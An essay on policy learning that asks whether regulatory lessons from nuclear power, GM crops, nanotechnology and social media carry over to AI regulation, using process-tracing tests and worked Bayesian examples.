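# Does regulatory learning carry over from one technology to the next? Social media, biotechnology, nuclear power and AI policy

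## What does it mean for a regulatory lesson to carry over?

Policy learning is a change in what people believe about a public problem, or about the tools for dealing with it, that comes from experience, evidence or discussion. Political scientists took up the idea in the 1970s to correct the view that policy simply follows the strongest political pressure. It matters for technology because governments can usually draw on their experience with earlier technologies when a new one arrives. Before they turned to artificial intelligence, they had dealt with nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops for decades, and with social media for a shorter time and less happily. Legislators, companies and campaigners now constantly appeal to that experience, but it is harder to establish whether it has changed anyone's mind.

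In a Substack post of 2 November, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) drew an analogy between AI and water pollution. "We don't let corporations dump a bunch of chemicals in our water," she wrote, and then just hope that nobody gets hurt. She added that frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are not exempt from existing law, and that Congress should do more to protect people.

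This would describe learning only if three things were true. Warren, or other members of Congress, would need to hold some belief about how pollution law performed, such as that permits before a factory discharges anything work better than lawsuits afterwards. They would need to have formed that belief from the record of pollution control, rather than held it all along. And the belief would need to change what they want for AI, perhaps by leading them to demand approval before release when they otherwise would not have. A few lines on Substack cannot establish any of this, because a senator who had always wanted tighter rules for companies could have written the same words without learning anything from pollution control.

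Warren's example is a success to copy, but appeals to social media are usually warnings. Luca Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, recalls the years after 2017, when Belli co-founded a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter and social media companies began to let outside researchers see internal data. US law never required that access, so the companies could withdraw it at any time. This is closer to a lesson in the technical sense, because Belli identifies a particular tool (voluntary access), reports how it worked, and gives a reason for its failure that others could check.

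### Puzzling and powering

Dunlop and Radaelli, in *Systematizing Policy Learning*, define learning as the updating of beliefs. They wanted a minimal definition because scholars had described learning in so many ways. They narrowed 833 journal articles to 86, added books and other pieces, and found eleven different dimensions in these descriptions. The beliefs can concern the ideas behind a policy, its performance, or the institutions that make it. People update them by dealing with one another, appraising their own experience (often of failure) or analysing evidence, and most likely by some mix of these.

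An older definition comes from Hugh Heclo, whose 1974 study of social policy in Britain and Sweden started much of this work. He defined learning as a fairly lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. Whether learning means a change in beliefs or in behaviour determines whether some cases count. Suppose legislators conclude from social media that they should have acted sooner, write an AI bill based on that lesson, and lose the vote. Bennett and Howlett (1992), in *The lessons of learning*, observe that most theorists recognise learning only where it results in some policy change, which would exclude this case. If learning means updated beliefs, the case counts as a blocked lesson, one that policymakers drew and believed but could not enact. That category is useful for studying the US Congress.

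Heclo's most quoted idea is that governments both "power" and "puzzle", which Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, made the starting point for a theory of policy change. Powering means assembling votes, money and allies until the preferred policy goes through. Puzzling means working out what to do when nobody is sure, and Heclo called policymaking "a form of collective puzzlement on society's behalf". Senators are puzzling when they ask whether a new legal duty would make an AI company more careful, and powering when they count votes for it.

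Learning and power are hard to separate in practice. Bennett and Howlett treat learning as only a partial corrective to theories of power, because it always happens in institutions where someone already holds authority, and because political interests affect what officials learn and remember. So people who bargain hard over an AI law may still have learned from an earlier technology, and the information presented at a well-informed hearing may not have decided the vote.

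Heclo also observed that much everyday policymaking involves very little puzzling and resembles a conditioned reflex, in which officials respond to a new problem by analogy to policies they already have. He contrasted this with a more searching process of trial and error, in which policymakers study and criticise what they did before. The reflex makes lessons in AI law hard to identify, since a familiar form of rule may appear in a new statute only because the drafters knew it. Carry-over here means any feature of one technology's regulation that reappears in the regulation of a later one, whatever the cause. One possible cause is learning. Another is inheritance, the reuse of a law, agency or template because it is at hand, which requires no view about whether the old rule worked.

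### Who learns, what, and with what effect

Bennett and Howlett compared five rival theories of policy learning on who learns, what they learn, and what effect the learning has on policy.

Theorists disagreed widely about who learns. Heclo pointed to "policy middlemen", people who stand where different groups meet and have access to powerful institutions. Lloyd Etheredge pointed to civil servants, and Paul Sabatier to an "advocacy coalition", a set of officials, researchers, journalists and interest-group leaders who share a belief system and coordinate over a period of years. The question matters in practice for AI because, if the people who watched social media regulation fail are not the people drafting AI bills, someone has to pass on what they learned. Belli, who worked on a platform's ethics team and later published advice for chatbot regulators, could plausibly do this, although publishing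 an article does not in itself give an author access to legislators.

Policymakers may learn how to run an agency, which instruments work, or what policy is for. Sabatier doubted that they often learn the last of these. He argued that people's deepest commitments hardly change, and that when the core of a policy does change, the cause is usually something outside the field, such as an economic shock or a new governing coalition. If he is right, AI lawmakers should be learning about which instruments work much more often than about what policy is for.

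Bennett and Howlett distinguished three kinds of learning by who learns, what they learn and what changes as a result. In government learning, state officials learn about process and change their organisations. In lesson-drawing, networks of people in and around a policy field learn about instruments and change programmes. In social learning, broader policy communities learn new ideas and may replace the whole framework.

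Later scholars often sort learning by its content, in slightly different terms. Vagionaki and Trein, in *Learning in Political Analysis*, describe instrumental learning as the evaluation of policy tools and designs based on implementation, experiments or pilot studies. A regulator learns instrumentally when it finds that voluntary accident reports are late and incomplete, and makes reporting compulsory for the next technology. Social learning changes how people interpret a problem. Officials learn in this sense when they stop blaming a platform's harms on badly behaved users and start blaming the product's design, and they may apply the new interpretation to chatbots. Political learning, as Dunlop and Radaelli use the term, concerns which policy changes help at elections. More broadly, it covers the positions and strategies that win allies and legislative fights. A legislator who writes an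 AI bill about children after seeing child-safety bills attract votes from both parties has learned about Congress, but may not have learned anything about AI.

That last type can be hard for an outsider to tell from the others, because the legislator will probably defend the bill by citing what social media did to children, and may sincerely believe that argument. A bill can also rest on several types at once.

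### How deep the change goes

Hall separated policy into three layers, which he illustrated with old-age pensions. The goal, at the top, is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the instrument is a pension, and the setting is the level of benefit. Learning can alter any of these layers, and Hall defined the orders of policy change by the highest layer it alters.

First-order change adjusts the settings of policy instruments without changing the instruments or the goals. In Hall's study of British economic policy from 1970 to 1989, most of the annual budget was change of this kind. The Treasury looked at last year's results and next year's forecasts, then adjusted an interest rate or the balance of tax and spending. Second-order change brings in new instruments for the same goals, as when Britain adopted a new system of monetary control in 1971 and "cash limits" on public spending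 in 1976. Third-order change also changes the goals, or at least their ranking, as in Britain's turn from Keynesian to monetarist economic management.

A third-order change is a change of policy paradigm, Hall's term for the framework of ideas policymakers use to decide which goals to pursue, which instruments to use and what sort of problem they are facing. Hall based the idea on Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. By this analogy, years of adjusting settings and swapping instruments do not add up to a new paradigm. Supporters of rival paradigms also understand the world differently, so they may not agree on what evidence would settle the matter. The outcome then depends on who has authority and resources, and on whether visible policy failures have discredited the people in charge.

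In AI regulation, moving the deadline for reporting a safety incident from fifteen days to three would be a first-order change. Replacing published safety plans with licences would be a second-order change. A third-order change would be for a government to stop treating AI as a consumer product and start treating it as a potential source of catastrophe that the state must be able to stop. Claims about the lessons of history ("we waited too long") tend to concern third-order change, while statutes consist largely of instruments and settings, so such a claim may have little to do with a statute's actual provisions.

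A lesson can carry over and still be wrong. Hall defines social learning as a deliberate attempt to adjust goals or techniques in response to past experience and new information. He adds in a footnote, reproduced on the web page *Social Learning*, that governments can learn the "wrong" lessons just as children learn bad habits. Under this definition, a parliament that misread the history of nuclear power and wrote the misreading into an AI law would still have learned.

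### From places to technologies

Richard Rose's work is the closest to this subject. *What is Lesson-Drawing?* (Rose, 1991) asks when, and how far, a programme that is effective in one place can transfer to another. In Rose's view, governments do not normally look for new knowledge unless they are dissatisfied. They can then turn to their own past, speculate about the future, or examine what others are doing now. Someone who looks abroad scans the available programmes, builds a simplified model of how a promising one works, and compares it with the programme that is causing discontent at home.

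The result may be a straight copy, though Rose thought this happened only where conditions in the two places were virtually identical. More often the borrower adapts the original, combines two or more programmes, or takes only inspiration. Rose calls adaptation "emulation", a word other scholars use for copying a prestigious or familiar model without assessing it. A lesson can also be negative. Bennett and Howlett distinguish a government that examined a foreign programme and decided against it from one that had never heard of it. The two may end up with identical laws, but only the first has learned. Much of what people say about social media and AI takes this negative form, and such a lesson should lead to a visible effort to avoid something.

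Nearly all the research that grew from this work is about how policies move between places. Vagionaki and Trein's review covers studies of hospital reforms, unemployment benefits, and smoking rules that spread from American cities to states. The units are countries or regions throughout. Rose allowed for searching across time as well as space. But a lesson that passes from a source technology, such as social media, to a target technology, such as AI, comes from neither a foreign programme nor an earlier version of the same programme.

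When a regulatory lesson is applied to a new technology, the same Congress or European Commission, perhaps with some of the same staff, has to regulate something that behaves differently. This is unlike one city copying another's smoking ban, where a different council regulates the same product. It removes the familiar worry about whether foreign institutions could run the borrowed programme, but raises some new ones.

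The success of a rule is harder to compare across technologies than across countries. Researchers who study hospital reforms can compare health spending before and after a reform and ask whether other governments responded to the results. Legislators have no common measure of how well a rule worked that applies to reactors, news feeds and language models alike. Governments can also reuse rules much more easily across technologies, because they already have the old statute and the old agency. Carry-over is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it would be between countries. Timing can also be a lesson. Belli wants regulators of chatbots to learn from the failure to regulate social media before its harms became widespread, which is a lesson about when to act as much as about what to do.

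Whether a lesson carries over depends mainly on whether the two technologies are alike in the respect that matters. Most disagreements about the lessons of an earlier technology are about that resemblance. Suppose a legislator thinks voluntary audits of AI companies have a 50% chance of failing. Suppose also that the social media record would raise that estimate to 80% if AI companies respond to pressure much as social media companies did, and would leave it at 50% if they do not. Let *q* be the probability the legislator assigns to the resemblance. The new estimate is then 0.8*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*). Full confidence gives 80%, even odds give 65%, and a legislator who sees no resemblance stays at 50%. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree on every fact about social media and still reasonably differ over AI.

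### AI policy in December 2026

AI policies that might reflect such lessons vary considerably. The European Union has the broadest statute. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a short list of practices, puts duties on systems it classes as high-risk (such as those used in hiring or medical devices), and adds separate obligations for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. The high-risk rules are scheduled to come last.

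In the United States, the states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York followed in December 2025 with its RAISE Act, which also applies to frontier developers. A separate California law, from October 2025, covers companion chatbots and addresses harms, particularly to minors, similar to those raised in the arguments over social media.

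Congress has produced proposals, but in September 2026 PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026) reported that it had yet to agree on meaningful safeguards, even as some prominent figures in the industry were calling for stronger oversight. By early December it had still passed no general law on frontier AI. One idea under discussion that month, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are meeting a "duty of care", meaning that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Until such a law passes, federal AI policy is the most likely place to find blocked lessons.

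China has regulated AI through a series of narrower measures, most of them from its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, rules on "deep synthesis" (synthetic images, audio and video) in January 2023, and interim measures on generative AI services in August 2023. The first of these took effect most of a year before ChatGPT was released, so Chinese officials already had their own algorithm rules to draw on when they wrote rules for chatbots.

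## How can real learning be told from symbolic learning?

Suppose a legislature passes an AI law that requires developers to open their models to outside researchers, and the sponsor says that social media taught everyone why this is necessary. That may be true, but the requirement could have come about in other ways. The sponsor may have copied it from a much-admired foreign law without asking whether it worked there, or a drafter may have pasted it in from an old bill on platforms. A committee chair may have granted it to universities that wanted it, in exchange for support on something else. It may also have no connection with social media, since anyone who regulates a complicated product is likely to think of letting outsiders inspect it.

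A legislator may also talk about the lessons of social media for years without the law changing. The talk may be empty, or the legislator may mean it but never have the votes.

Vagionaki and Trein concede that political scientists have "no established standard" for telling learning from mimicry or emulation. Some scholars count a government as learning if it adopts policies that succeeded elsewhere. Others have measured learning by how near the earlier adopters were, or by how much of the population a policy already covered, but a government that copied its neighbours without thinking would also score highly on those measures. Vagionaki and Trein sensibly suggest asking whether decision-makers intended to learn, but intentions are about as hard to observe as beliefs.

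Radaelli (2007), in *Does Regulatory Impact Assessment "Make Institutions Think"?*, complained that studies of learning rarely specify what would count as its absence. Radaelli chose a period of ten to fifteen years, because any organisation that has survived thirty or forty years must have learned something, while over a very short period almost everything looks like inertia. Interviews are also unreliable, because officials would rather tell a story about learning than one about coercion and defeat.

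Radaelli looked for learning in Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which had all used regulatory impact assessment for about a decade. This procedure requires officials to estimate a proposed rule's effects before adopting it, and its promoters expected it to change how institutions think. Radaelli found more evidence that governments imitated one another than that they worked out what succeeded, and even imitation was an unconvincing explanation until he added political learning. Given this record for a tool meant partly to make officials learn, a sponsor who introduces an AI bill by recounting the history of earlier regulation has not thereby shown that the bill improves on it.

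### What lessons are for

Political scientists have a long-standing account of why people cite evidence that has not changed their minds. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises Carol Weiss's 1979 paper of that name, on what it means for policymakers to "use" research. In Weiss's political model, interests or ideology have already settled where people stand, and research becomes ammunition for whichever side likes the findings. In the tactical model, an agency under pressure to act can reply that it is studying the problem, and the findings hardly matter. Weiss did not think it improper to use research as ammunition, so long as nobody distorts it. An account of what went wrong with an earlier technology can serve either purpose as well as a research paper can.

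Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, contrasts instrumental use, where an organisation wants knowledge to do its job better, with two symbolic uses. In legitimising use, the organisation draws on knowledge to look competent and defend its claim to money or jurisdiction. In substantiating use, it does so to support a particular position against opponents. An agency that says it should oversee AI because it understands the failures of social media regulation is using a lesson to legitimise itself. A company that cites the history of nuclear power to argue against AI licences is substantiating a position, though either organisation may also be right.

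Organisations that depend on their results have a practical reason to find out what works, so Boswell expects symbolic use to be more common in organisations that earn their legitimacy through what they say and decide. An inspectorate that visits reactors is closer to the first kind and a legislature to the second, so lessons announced in a legislature deserve more suspicion. Substantiating use should be most common where people disagree about a policy but accept that evidence ought to settle the matter, as in much of the argument over AI.

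Boswell treats publicity as one indicator of why an organisation uses knowledge. An organisation that uses knowledge to improve its work has no particular reason to tell anyone, while one that wants legitimacy will advertise widely, and one that wants to win an argument will advertise selectively. The lessons that are easiest to find in the public record will therefore tend to be symbolic.

Boswell's own case was the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 with the stated aim of supplying research for better policy. Boswell interviewed nine officials, collected questionnaires from ten and sat in on three meetings. The network published a study of how countries receive asylum seekers in May 2006, when the directive on that subject was already in force. Few Commission staff outside the team that ran the network knew of its studies, although the Commission was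 sending glossy brochures about them to members of the European Parliament. Boswell concluded that the network's main function had been to confer legitimacy. She chose this case because symbolic use was likely, so it illustrates such use but does not show how common it is.

Claiming to have learned can also protect an organisation from criticism. An organisation that admits past mistakes and says it has learned from them is harder to criticise than one that defends its record, because the critics' best examples now date from before the lesson. Talk of lessons can then hide an ordinary contest for power. Learning is symbolic when an organisation uses lessons in this defensive way, or to justify a position it already held, without changing its beliefs.

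### Four tests

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so a test has to look for something that a changed belief would probably have left behind.

The timing test is whether the belief about the old technology came before the position on the new one. If the sponsor of the researcher-access clause had demanded it in 2023 but first mentioned social media in 2025, social media is unlikely to have persuaded them. Old speeches, votes and early drafts can usually establish the order. Vagionaki and Trein note that learning can be a by-product of a policy change instead of its cause, and the test will miss learning of this sort. Officials may adopt an AI rule in a hurry and only later work out why it helps, in which case they have learned from the AI rule and not from social media.

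A case passes the performance test if someone cited evidence of how well the old rule worked. Emulation and inheritance, by definition, do not involve such evidence. An audit, an enforcement record or an inspector's testimony would count. A statement that social media harmed teenagers would not, because it describes the technology rather than a rule. Luca Belli's criticism of voluntary data access does count. People can quote an evaluation for show, and someone who wants to substantiate a position will tend to quote the parts that support it. A memo is better evidence of learning if its author wrote it for colleagues instead of the public and also discussed where the old rule did well.

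For the design test, an investigator looks for a detail that is hard to explain without the source technology. Suppose the access clause forbids a company from cutting off researchers for a year after they publish something unflattering. A drafter thinking only about AI would probably not have come up with that, but one who had seen a platform shut out its critics might. By contrast, if the AI law contains a definition that serves no purpose there but appears in a platform bill, the drafter plainly copied it, which is evidence of inheritance. The most telling detail is therefore a correction, in which the new law changes a part of the old arrangement that failed.

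One test of real learning is whether the lesson goes against the interests of whoever draws it. People readily find lessons that suit them, so a lesson is more believable if those who draw it stand to lose money, votes or powers. An AI company that studies another industry and concludes that it should need a licence is more convincing than one that concludes it should regulate itself. But outsiders often misjudge where a company's interests lie. A large company, for example, may welcome a licence that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

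People also act against their interests under pressure. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, discuss a case from Chile, where a public appeal against inequality put pressure on the right-wing opposition to help abolish a tax subsidy. The opposition held a senate majority and could have refused, but it voted for abolition, against its earlier position and the preferences of its core supporters. The appeal explains that vote well enough even if the opposition never changed its mind about the subsidy. Acting against one's interests is therefore evidence against purely symbolic learning, but political learning remains a possible explanation.

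### Hoops and smoking guns

These tests come from process tracing, a method for testing a causal claim about a single case by looking in the record for traces the claimed cause should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence", selected and analysed in the light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it is more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. Collier sorts tests by whether passing is necessary, sufficient, both or neither for accepting an explanation.

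A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain viable, though passing does not prove the explanation true. Collier teaches the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone drugs a stable boy by hiding opium in curried mutton. The curry hides the taste, so the culprit must have known or decided that curry would be served. The prime suspect, a stranger who had no say in what the household ate, fails the test. Several people in the household pass it, though most of them are innocent.

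BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, traces the smoking-gun test to the image of a murder suspect holding a recently fired gun. Finding the gun makes the case very strong, but failing to find it weakens the case only somewhat, because many murderers get rid of the weapon.

Evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient to confirm an explanation, such as Elizabeth Warren's comparison of AI with water pollution, is called a straw in the wind. A doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, would be ideal, but BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators can rarely find evidence that strong.

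The timing test is a hoop test. The performance test usually is too, because if a legislature really learned how an old rule worked, somebody should have mentioned it. But the record may omit private conversations, so failing this test weakens the claim of learning without ruling it out. The design and cost tests are closer to smoking guns. Collier warns against treating the categories rigidly, because the same evidence can serve as a different test when the hypothesis changes. For example, a paragraph copied from a platform bill is a smoking gun for the claim that the drafter used that bill, but only a straw in the wind for the claim that the drafter learned from it.

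### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, shows how well these tests can distinguish real learning from symbolic learning. All the numbers here are invented.

Before reading the record, an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that the researcher-access clause came from real learning. The timing test comes first. If the learning was real, there is a 95% chance that the documents will show the belief about social media before the position on AI, with the other 5% allowing for lost or misleading papers. If it was not real, there is still a 60% chance, because many people distrusted social media companies before they had any view on AI. The sponsor passes, and the revised probability is

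(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.285 ÷ 0.705 ≈ 0.40.

So passing the hoop test raises the figure from 30% to about 40%. Failing it would have cut the figure to about 5%.

Next the investigator looks for a smoking gun, such as the ban on cutting off critical researchers. The chance of finding such a detail is 0.4 if the learning was real, since most lessons leave nothing so distinctive, and 0.05 if it was not. Finding the detail raises the probability that the learning was real from about 40% to about 84%. If the investigator searches and does not find it, the probability returns to 30%, where it was before the timing test.

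*Bayesian Reasoning for Qualitative Replication Analysis* gives the rule in terms of odds, which makes these results easier to understand. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its chance if the rival is true. The investigator started at odds of 3 to 7. The timing test multiplied them by about 1.6 (0.95 ÷ 0.6) and the design detail by 8 (0.4 ÷ 0.05), for final odds of about 5.4 to 1.

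Odds also keep the evidence separate from a reader's starting opinion. Fairfield and Charman point out that readers who find a hypothesis less plausible than its author does will want stronger evidence before they accept it. After the same two findings, someone who began at 10% would reach 58%, and someone who began at 60% would reach 95%. They still disagree, but both can accept that the evidence multiplied the odds by nearly thirteen. The ratios for the two findings can be multiplied this way only if the findings are independent. A speech, the press release about it and the newspaper report of it amount to one piece of evidence, so multiplying three ratios would count it three times.

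Critics have doubted whether Bayesian arithmetic is worth the trouble, and Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) replied to them in *Understanding Bayesianism*. The doubt is reasonable where the inputs are guesses, as they would be for almost any AI law. But careful weighing can change a conclusion. *Bayesian Reasoning for Qualitative Replication Analysis* re-examines published research on climate politics and largely supports Aklin and Mildenberger's argument, but its inference differs from the conclusions of Vormedal and colleagues. Even without numbers, an investigator using the method has to ask how likely the evidence would be if the favoured explanation were wrong. In the example, that likelihood was 60% for the timing test, which is why passing it added so little.

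### Mixed motives and binding words

One objection is that people seldom have a single motive. The sponsor of the access clause may sincerely believe that voluntary access failed, want credit for standing up to technology companies, and owe the universities a favour. Collier's original article assumed that rival explanations exclude one another. In a 2019 addendum, he acknowledges that they need not, and recommends work by Sherry Zaks on how they can overlap.

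The worked example treated learning and its absence as mutually exclusive, which is legitimate if the hypothesis is narrow enough. The hypothesis that "the clause would have been weaker if the sponsor had not changed their mind about voluntary access" is either true or false, whatever else the sponsor wanted. Such a finding is about a clause, not a person, so one statute can contain a clause that came from learning, another that a drafter inherited and a third that somebody traded for votes.

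Mixed motives are also no reason to assume that learning is only symbolic. Dunlop, Maggetti and colleagues (2012), in *The many uses of regulatory impact assessment*, analysed 31 cases from the EU and the UK and sorted the uses of these assessments into political, instrumental, communicative and perfunctory. They found that instrumental use was "not so rare" and that communicative and political use differed less than people commonly suppose. Impact assessments differ from AI bills, but the finding argues against starting from a near-zero probability of real learning.

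Another objection is that symbolic talk can bind the people who engage in it. If a minister has promised for years never to repeat the mistake of voluntary rules, opponents can quote the promise back, and the minister may have hired staff who take it literally. Boswell's study of the migration network partly supports this objection. At first the Commission had little idea of what the network was for beyond looking scientifically respectable. From about 2004 it began choosing topics that fitted its planned proposals and describing the network as support for policymaking. Boswell doubted that practice had changed as much, because the officials meant to use the studies mostly got their information elsewhere. The talk had therefore come to influence what the network studied, but there was much less sign that it influenced policy.

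Because a speaker's motives can change, each judgment about learning should specify the date it applies to. If a speaker cited a lesson in 2023 without believing it, that was symbolic learning, even if the speaker later supports a binding rule. The later support is real learning if the speaker has come to believe the lesson by then, and political learning if backing out had only become too embarrassing.

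### Six verdicts

The record of a claimed lesson can support any of six verdicts.

| Verdict | What happened | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Real learning | A changed belief about what works altered a rule, or led policymakers to avoid an old one | A belief that predates the position, and discussion of how the old rule performed; ideally a detail that corrects an old fault, or a cost to the lesson's holder |
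| Political learning | Policymakers discovered which positions win votes, allies or legislative fights | Proposals that change after a vote or with a new coalition, while the evidence about the old rule stays the same |
| Emulation | Policymakers copied a prestigious or familiar model without assessing it | Praise for the model's standing, and silence about its results |
| Inheritance | Policymakers reused a law, agency or template because it was at hand | Shared text, staff or powers, and no assessment of how the original worked |
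| Symbolic learning | Talk of lessons justified an existing position or deflected criticism | A position that predates the lesson, wide or selective publicity, and no provision that depends on the lesson |
| Blocked lesson | Policymakers drew and believed a lesson but could not enact it | An early belief, a specific proposal, real effort on its behalf, and a veto, lost vote or retreat |

Some clauses fit none of these because they didn't come from a lesson. For example, the universities may have got researcher access purely as part of a bargain, or the drafters may have thought of it with no earlier technology in mind.

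Whether emulation counts as learning is open to dispute. Radaelli treats it as a kind of learning, because a government that copies its peers has at least learned what will make it look legitimate. This definition makes sense for a study of how procedures spread between countries. It is less helpful for judging whether an old technology taught lawmakers what works, since a copied rule may have failed when it was first used.

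Blocked lessons and symbolic learning are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both produce talk but no law. Dunlop (2019), in *Policy Failure and Learning*, lists lessons that nobody applies as one way learning ends in policy failure, and gives public inquiries as the example. Vagionaki and Trein describe policymakers who learn about a new instrument and then drop it because it would do them too much political harm. A legislator can easily introduce a bill knowing it will fail, so introducing one is not enough to show that a lesson was blocked. Better evidence would be that the sponsor gave up something of value to get the bill through, such as a committee seat, a donor or another bill, and still lost.

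## Did earlier technologies learn from one another?

Before AI, regulators dealt with several contested technologies in succession. Civil nuclear power provoked disputes around the world in the 1970s and 1980s. Genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered to, for example, resist insects or survive a weedkiller, did the same in Europe in the 1990s. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, became a policy problem around 2000, when the argument over GM crops was far from over. Each time, officials drew lessons from the earlier technology, and enough years have passed to examine what those lessons were.

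Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues, in *From Bio to Nano*, looked back at GM crops for lessons that might help with nanotechnology. In early 2004 they interviewed ten people who had been close to British and European GM policy, including regulators, an industry scientist, research funders and campaigners.

### From reactors to crops

In the 1970s, civil nuclear power had trouble winning public acceptance. British bodies such as the National Radiological Protection Board responded with increasingly elaborate procedures for quantitative risk assessment, building on methods from the chemical industry. Experts listed the mishaps that could occur, traced the pathways by which each might do harm, and estimated probabilities for each pathway and for the whole system.

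European governments began negotiating rules for GM organisms in the 1980s. They adopted this broad template and applied it product by product, as Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution advised. A European directive made it law in 1990. Britain enacted the directive the same year and assigned a new Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE) to judge each application.

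The negotiators added a requirement that companies look for possible hazards before there was any evidence of them. People called the system "precautionary" because of this requirement and because it was in place before there were any products. This approach might have been a lesson from older industries, but Kearnes and colleagues don't report who argued for it or why. Their evidence that the template came from nuclear power and chemicals is also indirect, since it comes from published work and their interviews concern how the system performed once it existed.

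### What case-by-case review missed

John Beringer, a former chair of ACRE, illustrated the main difficulty with an insect-resistant oilseed rape. The committee could work out that one variety would cover only a small share of British farmland, and so would kill few insects overall and have little effect on the birds that eat them. The committee would probably approve it. But if every farmer grew such crops, the effect would be enormous, and Beringer asked where the mechanism was "to put it all together".

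Genes raised the same problem, because crops can cross and combine them. As Beringer put it, the first applicant has an easy time, the second has to consider the first applicant's gene, and the fourth has to consider three others. With *n* genes in circulation, there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible combinations of two or more. Four genes give 11 combinations and ten give 1,013. A committee that examines one product at a time never reviews them all, and Beringer thought in 2004 that nobody had come close to solving the problem.

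Julie Hill, another former member, described how ACRE attached such strict conditions to field trials that it learned nothing from them about what would happen at commercial scale. Its caution left it without a sound basis for its most important decision, which was about commercial planting.

Many people had a different kind of concern. They believed that governments and companies had already made the decision, that shoppers would lose the ability to choose, and that a few corporations would control the food supply. ACRE assessed the probability of harm from a particular plant, so it had no way to consider these concerns. Officials accepted only objections about safety, which meant people had to present their other objections as safety concerns. Even Greenpeace officially argued from scientific risk, though its chief scientist acknowledged that values lay behind some of its campaigning. Beringer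 complained that ministers wanted a system that relieved them of making decisions, and that they kept handing contentious questions to ACRE as questions about safety.

Nuclear power had already exposed this weakness in case-by-case assessment. Its opponents worried about accumulating waste, dependence on plutonium, and very unlikely but disastrous accidents, and Kearnes and colleagues argue that case-by-case assessment could settle none of these concerns. Officials dismissed these opponents as emotional and misinformed, and later treated critics of GM crops in much the same way. If regulators had studied how nuclear risk assessment performed before designing the rules for GM crops, they would probably have included a way to add up cumulative effects or to discuss what the technology was for.

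Regulators of GM crops therefore mostly inherited procedure from nuclear power rather than learning from it. Officials reused an available procedure along with its known fault. Kearnes and colleagues describe a general tendency among regulators to "fight the last war", but here regulators reused earlier methods without asking whether they had worked. The duty to look for hazards in advance may be an exception.

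European governments did learn from their own experience with GM crops, but late and with some setbacks. Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany and Norway created new forms of public dialogue, while Britain held two national conferences in the mid-1990s that had no visible effect on policy. By the end of the 1990s the EU had in effect stopped approving GM crops. It also spent four years revising the 1990 directive, and the 2001 version covers wider ecological effects.

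### The fear of another GM

Nanotechnology seemed likely to cause a similar fight. *Not Another GMO* (Jaspers, 2012) describes the political problems it shared with GM food. Scientists were unsure of the risks, and some carbon nanotubes resembled asbestos fibres. Critics warned of "grey goo", an imagined mass of self-replicating machines that consumes everything on Earth, much as critics of GM food had warned of "Frankenfoods". Large and often unpopular companies stood to profit from both technologies. At a gathering in the European Parliament in 2003, the British Green MEP Caroline Lucas warned that innovation was outpacing regulation, and other participants called for a moratorium.

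In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnologies. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement "upstream"?*, attribute this partly to concern that nanotechnologies would suffer the fate of GM food. They interviewed 24 people with a stake in the debate, including members of the inquiry. The academies' report of July 2004 dismissed self-replicating machines and concentrated on particles that might cross the body's natural barriers. It made 21 recommendations and advised treating nanoparticles "as if they were hazardous" and regulating them as new substances.

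The inquiry also differed from ACRE in its remit, which covered ethical and social questions as well as safety, and in its working group, which included people from consumer protection, environmental work and the social sciences. The academies took the unusual step, for them, of commissioning a public survey and workshops, and did so before most people had heard of nanotechnology. Britain's public debate on GM crops, *GM Nation?*, took place in 2003, when many participants had already made up their minds. These changes corrected specific faults of the earlier process, so by the design test they are good evidence of learning. The evidence also passes the timing test, since a House of Lords committee had called for wider public dialogue in 2000. However, some of the learning came from "mad cow" disease, which had damaged trust in official scientific advice in the same years and prompted a similar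 recommendation.

Corporate Watch (2004), a campaign group, gave a less flattering account of the government's motives. It alleged that the responsible minister, Lord Sainsbury, had already declared that nanotechnology raised no social issues and wanted the academies to "park" the controversy by pronouncing it safe. If so, the inquiry began as symbolic learning. But Corporate Watch thought the plan had backfired, because the report vindicated people who had been raising concerns.

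Meanwhile, EU spending on nanotechnology rose from about €45 million a year between 1998 and 2002 to a planned €3.5 billion for 2007–2013, or about €500 million a year. These figures somewhat overstate the increase, because the €3.5 billion budget line also covered other materials and production technologies (Hansen and Gee, 2014, *Adequate and anticipatory research on the potential hazards of emerging technologies*). Jaspers calls the European Commission the world's largest funder of nanotechnology research.

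The EU also had more scientific advice. Partly because of the GM controversy, it had set up the European Food Safety Authority in 2002 and three new scientific committees, on consumer products, on health and environmental risks, and on newly identified risks. In 2006 the committee on new risks warned that existing methods of testing toxicity might not work for nanoparticles. Between 2001 and 2012 the Commission also spent almost €19 million, about 0.4% of its nanotechnology budget, on projects about ethical, legal and social questions. Some of these projects trained campaign groups or organised public discussions.

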